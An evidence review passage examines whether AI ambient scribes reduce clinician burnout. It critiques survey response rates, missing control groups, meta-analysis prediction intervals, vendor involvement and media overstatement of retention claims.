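The other widely cited study is *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* (You, Dbouk and colleagues, 2025). It combined separate surveys at Mass General Brigham and Emory Healthcare, two of the five centers in the later JAMA study. At Mass General Brigham, 873 clinicians joined a pilot of two AI scribes between February and July 2024. The researchers measured burnout with the Professional Fulfillment Index before the clinicians started and again after 42 and 84 days.

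*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, the review from August 2026, also covers smaller before-and-after studies at Akron Children's Hospital, the University of Iowa and Sutter Health:

| Where | Clinicians compared | Burned out before | Burned out after | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six health systems | 186 | 51.9% | 38.8% | 13.1 | 25% |
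| Mass General Brigham, 42 days | 265 | 50.6% | 29.4% | 21.2 | 42% |
| Mass General Brigham, 84 days | 192 | 52.6% | 30.7% | 21.9 | 42% |
| Akron Children's | 51 | 54.9% | 33.3% | 21.6 | 39% |
| Iowa | 35 | 69% | 43% | 26 | 38% |
| Sutter | 57 | 42.1% | 35.1% | 7.0 | 17% |

The counts for Akron and Sutter are inferred from the review's totals and percentages. In groups this small, a few people change the percentages a lot. The 7-point fall at Sutter represents four clinicians, and the 26-point fall at Iowa represents nine.

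### The 21% figure

The 21% fall in burnout that news reports quote is in percentage points, from 50.6% to 29.4%. A relative decline of 21% would have left burnout at about 40%. Mass General Brigham's press release, *Ambient documentation technologies reduce physician burnout*, called the fall a "21.2% absolute reduction", which is correct but easy to misread. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI reduces clinician burnout at Mass General Brigham, Emory* shortened this to a "21% decline". The press release also gives 21.2 as the result at 84 days, but in the paper it is the result at 42 days. The two results differ by less than one point, so this hardly matters.

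The burnout result comes from the 265 clinicians at Mass General Brigham who answered both surveys, or 30% of those enrolled there. By day 84, the response rate had fallen to 22%. Both accounts also cite more than 1,400 clinicians, but that total includes everyone who enrolled in the two pilots.

Emory asked clinicians how their documentation process affected their wellbeing but didn't measure burnout. The researchers could match both surveys for only 62 of the 557 participants, and among those 62, the number who gave a positive answer rose from 1 to 20.

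### Why the surveys probably overstate the benefit

Low response rates could account for a good part of these results. Among the 265 respondents at Mass General Brigham, 56 fewer clinicians had burnout at 42 days. If nothing had changed for the 608 who didn't answer both surveys, the fall across the whole pilot would have been

56 ÷ 873 ≈ 6.4 percentage points.

That is a pessimistic assumption, since some of the others probably benefited too. But a clinician who gave up on the scribe after a week had little reason to fill in another long survey about it. You et al. acknowledge that their results may show a best case. Rebecca Mishuris, one of the senior authors, was much more enthusiastic when she told Becker's that people regard ambient AI as one of the most significant interventions for burnout ever.

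The participants were also volunteers, and there was no control group, so some of the improvement may reflect recovery from a bad spell or seasonal changes. For example, a clinician who started in May and answered again in late June may have felt better partly because she had a vacation coming.

National trends explain much less of the 13-point drop in 30 days. Physician burnout has been falling for several years, and the AMA's *Physician burnout rate continues to decline, falling to nearly 42%* reports a further drop in 2025. But even during the steepest recent decline, from 62.8% in 2021 to about 45% in 2023, burnout fell by less than one percentage point a month.

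Follow-up was also short, so the results may partly reflect the pleasure of having a new tool. Novelty is less likely to explain everything, because the improvement at Mass General Brigham lasted until at least day 84 and the Akron study ran for six months. But none of these studies covered years of use. After that long, clinicians might take the scribe for granted, or their employers might have filled the saved time with other work.

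Scribes don't always improve burnout scores. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of 79 clinicians at Hawaii Pacific Health, found no significant change in burnout symptoms. You et al. cite a study of 83 primary care clinicians in Michigan that also found no overall improvement. Both studies were small and could have missed a modest benefit.

The two randomized trials are better evidence that scribes help, because in both, exhaustion fell among clinicians with a scribe compared with those without one. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* treats the trials as the main evidence and the uncontrolled surveys as less certain support, which seems right.

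### What the meta-analysis adds

The August 2026 review's meta-analysis combined burnout rates from the six health systems, Mass General Brigham, and Akron into one estimate covering 502 clinicians. The combined odds ratio was 0.47, meaning the odds of burnout after getting a scribe were a little under half what they had been before. The 95% confidence interval was 0.25 to 0.86, and the 95% prediction interval was 0.06 to 3.82.

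The two intervals answer different questions. The confidence interval estimates the *average* effect across places like those in the studies, while the prediction interval estimates the effect in *one new place*. Imagine a clinic where half of the clinicians have burnout. The odds ratios translate into these shares after it introduces scribes:

| | Odds ratio | Clinicians with burnout afterwards |
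|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 0.47 | 32% |
| Confidence interval for the average effect | 0.25 to 0.86 | 20% to 46% |
| Prediction interval for a new clinic | 0.06 to 3.82 | 6% to 79% |

The average effect appears to be beneficial, but a manager can't rule out that burnout at her own clinic would stay the same or get worse, because the prediction interval for the odds ratio includes 1, the value for no effect. In the review, work exhaustion fell by an average of 0.35 points on a scale from 0 to 4, but the prediction interval ranged from a fall of 1.03 to a rise of 0.33.

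Burnout fell by fairly similar amounts in all three pooled studies. The prediction interval is so wide mainly because three studies are too few to tell how much results vary from place to place. To get a 95% interval, the standard formula multiplies the uncertainty by 12.7 when there are three studies, compared with about 2 when there are dozens.

The pooled results may also vary less than the evidence as a whole, because the review left out the burnout rates from Iowa and Sutter, which had the largest and smallest falls in percentage points.

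All three burnout studies in the meta-analysis lacked a control group, so the pooled estimate has the same problems with volunteers and missing responses. The reviewers rated their certainty about burnout as low, partly because they suspected that disappointing results had gone unpublished. The exhaustion estimate includes the two randomized trials, but the reviewers write that they pooled only scribe studies, and its third study instead tested GPT-4 as a tool for drafting replies to patients' messages.

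### More relief than the minutes explain

In the JAMA study, scribes saved about 16 minutes of documentation per 8 scheduled hours but didn't clearly reduce work outside working hours. Mishuris, also that study's senior author, said in Mass General Brigham's announcement that savings of this size are "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout". Olson and colleagues had the same difficulty explaining changes in burnout, since their clinicians reported saving only about 11 minutes of after-hours documentation per workday.

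Part of the gap comes from how researchers report burnout. A small average improvement can move many people across a cut-off if they start close to it. In the six health systems, an average improvement of a fifth of a step did this. Time savings are reported in minutes, without a cut-off, so a small saving looks small. But this can't be the whole explanation, because exhaustion scores also improved in the randomized trials, which compared averages.

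### Less mental effort

Scribes may make writing notes less tiring without making it much faster. In the study by Olson and colleagues, the task load of writing notes fell from 7.1 to 4.5 on a 10-point scale, a far larger change than the one in burnout. Time pressure, effort and mental demand all fell by about the same amount. The August review also describes a randomized crossover study by Hudson and colleagues, in which 40 clinicians' total task load was 47% lower with a scribe (118) than without one (221).

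British general practitioners gave similar answers. Of the 141 scribe users in *Ambient AI in primary care*, 70% said the software had reduced their mental workload during consultations, and only three said the software had increased it.

The best evidence that scribes don't work only by saving time comes from the UCLA trial, where physicians using DAX Copilot saved almost no measurable time but became less exhausted. Burnout probably improves less than task load because writing notes is only one of the things that exhaust physicians.

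However, none of the 21 studies in the review used a validated questionnaire to measure the effort of checking AI output. A physician may find it easier to write notes and still have to concentrate hard to spot a missing symptom. Olson and colleagues reported the average change for each measure, which doesn't show whether the clinicians whose task load fell most were the ones whose burnout improved.

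### Fewer details to remember until evening

A physician who puts off her notes until evening has to keep the details of perhaps 20 patients in mind all day. With a scribe, she may still finish them at 8 pm, but she starts from drafts that contain most of what people said during the visits. The work could become much less unpleasant even if her logged hours stayed the same.

Some of the comments collected by You et al. fit this. A general surgeon at Mass General Brigham found copying and editing drafts a nuisance, but fairly mindless compared with writing a note from scratch hours after the visit. A pediatrician there used the draft mainly as a check against forgetting anything, then wrote the note with their usual template. That pediatrician probably saved little or no time but still benefited from the scribe.

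These comments come from 159 people who chose to write them, and others had the opposite experience. A pulmonologist reported that the scribe added one to two hours of note-writing a day and left more notes unfinished at the end of clinic. Researchers could test the explanation by counting each clinician's unfinished notes at 6 pm and checking whether burnout improves most among clinicians whose count falls. Jefferson Health's faster chart closure would be relevant evidence, though it revealed little about working time.

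### More attention to patients

Clinicians often say that scribes let them listen properly. In the six health systems, agreement with the statement "I'm able to give patients my undivided attention" rose from 6.5 to 8.6 on a 10-point scale. Observers in Tan and colleagues' study in Singapore also recorded more eye contact when clinicians used a scribe.

Patients may not notice much difference. At Hawaii Pacific Health, Harvey and colleagues (2026) found no significant change in patients' ratings of whether their provider had listened to them. These ratings tend to be high, which leaves little room for improvement. A physician could also enjoy the conversation more even if her patient had always felt heard.

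Scribes probably reduce burnout more by reducing mental effort than by letting physicians pay more attention to patients. If better conversations were the main reason, physicians should also find their work more fulfilling. At Mass General Brigham, the share who met the threshold for professional fulfillment rose only from 34.0% to 37.4% after 42 days, which could easily be chance, while burnout fell by 21 points among the same people. In the Wisconsin trial, burnout scores clearly fell, while the rise in fulfillment was small and uncertain.

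### Support from the employer

A physician might also feel better because her employer spent money on a problem she had complained about for years. According to the AMA's 2025 comparison report, only 56.2% of physicians felt that their organization valued them to a great or moderate extent, so many could come to feel more valued.

Eric Boose, Cleveland Clinic's associate chief medical information officer, said the clinic presented the scribe as a gift and didn't require clinicians to see more patients in return, according to MedCity News' *Ambient Scribes Improve Clinician Retention, Cleveland Clinic Research Shows* (2026). If an employer demanded extra visits, the scribe might save as much time per note but reduce burnout much less.

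The Wisconsin trial gives some evidence that scribes don't reduce burnout mainly by making clinicians feel valued. All participants knew the health system would give them a scribe, including those who had to wait 6 or 12 weeks, but burnout scores improved more among those who already had one. Frustration with waiting could explain some of the difference, but the employer's promise alone doesn't seem to have been enough. A better test would measure how valued clinicians feel before and after a rollout, and compare employers that ask for more visits with those that don't.

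### Biased answers

People may also report less burnout than they feel. The survey in the six health systems wasn't anonymous, and Abridge sent it out at five of them. At least one of the paper's co-authors worked for the company, although the two researchers who analyzed the data received no payment from it. The follow-up questions on task load, attention and after-hours work began with "With Abridge", which reminded clinicians that they were rating a product, and those who wanted to keep using it had a reason to rate it favorably.

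The surveys at Mass General Brigham weren't anonymous, but clinicians who simply wanted to please their employer would probably have given better answers on every measure. Instead, they reported much less burnout, while their fulfillment and plans to leave barely changed. The surveys in Hawaii weren't anonymous either, and clinicians there reported saving hours a week but no significant improvement in burnout, so polite answers about a scribe don't automatically come with better burnout scores.

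Participants in the randomized trials also knew whether they had a scribe, so bias probably explains some of the improvement in every study, though more in the uncontrolled surveys than in the trials. Sick leave, reduced hours and resignations would be less prone to this bias than self-reported burnout.

### Retention at Cleveland Clinic

Cleveland Clinic has published the most prominent claim that scribes keep clinicians in their jobs. It began giving its outpatient clinicians a scribe from Ambience Healthcare in March 2025, and more than 4,000 were using it within four months. A little over a year later, 60.0% of users agreed or strongly agreed that the scribe had made them more likely to remain in practice (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*).

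MedCity News reported this and said in its headline that scribes improve retention, which goes well beyond the evidence. Merlino and colleagues give no turnover figures. They also don't state how many people answered the question or what share of users responded. Some of the co-authors work for Ambience. The paper mainly describes how to introduce a scribe quickly, with training sessions three times a day and live support around the clock.

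The question is easy to answer positively, because even a physician who never intended to quit can agree that a helpful tool makes her more likely to stay. A study by You and colleagues used a stricter test, asking clinicians about their plans to leave before and after they got a scribe. The share who intended to leave rose from 24.9% to 27.2% after 42 days, and fell from 28.3% to 26.6% among those who answered at 84 days. Neither change was statistically significant. These periods may be too short for people to reconsider their careers, but the results don't support the claim that scribes improve retention.

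Boose also said that several clinicians planned to delay retirement or keep working full time because of the scribe. Each physician who leaves costs an average of $800,000 to $1.3 million, according to Olson and colleagues. At the rough prices given earlier, $1,200 to $3,600 per physician a year, scribes for 1,000 physicians would cost $1.2 million to $3.6 million a year. Preventing one to five departures a year would cover that.

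An effect of this size would be very hard to detect at a single health system. If 70 of the 1,000 physicians normally leave each year, chance alone could easily move that number by 16 in either direction, which would hide a drop of five. Researchers would need to combine personnel records from many systems over several years, ideally comparing departments that got scribes early with those that got them late.

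### Work that scribes don't touch

Scribes don't answer portal messages, and Adler-Milstein and colleagues linked a high volume of them to exhaustion. Other software can draft replies, and 162 physicians had access to such drafts in the GPT-4 study that the August review included. After five weeks, their exhaustion had fallen by 0.33 points, about as much as in the scribe trials, even though they used only around 20% of the drafts. Messages may be as draining as notes, or physicians may report feeling better after a month with almost any promising new tool. The second explanation would be another reason to distrust surveys without a control group.

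Prior authorization is also a separate burden. Before an insurer will pay for certain drugs or tests, someone in the practice has to request approval and often argue for it. A thorough note may supply useful evidence, but a standard scribe doesn't fill in the form or call the insurer.

An AI scribe can't replace a missing nurse or receptionist. If a clinic is two medical assistants short, the physician may still have to take blood pressures and chase test results, however quickly she finishes her notes. Berg's *Mid-career physicians report higher burnout rates* also mentions heavy workloads early in a career and leadership duties later.

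Some physicians have less to gain from scribes because of the kinds of visits they have. Users at Mass General Brigham and Emory complained that scribes worked poorly for children's checkups, psychiatric visits and conversations about goals of care. Physicians in hospital-based specialties such as radiology, where scribes are of little use, did worse than physicians overall on three of the five wellbeing measures in the AMA's 2025 report.
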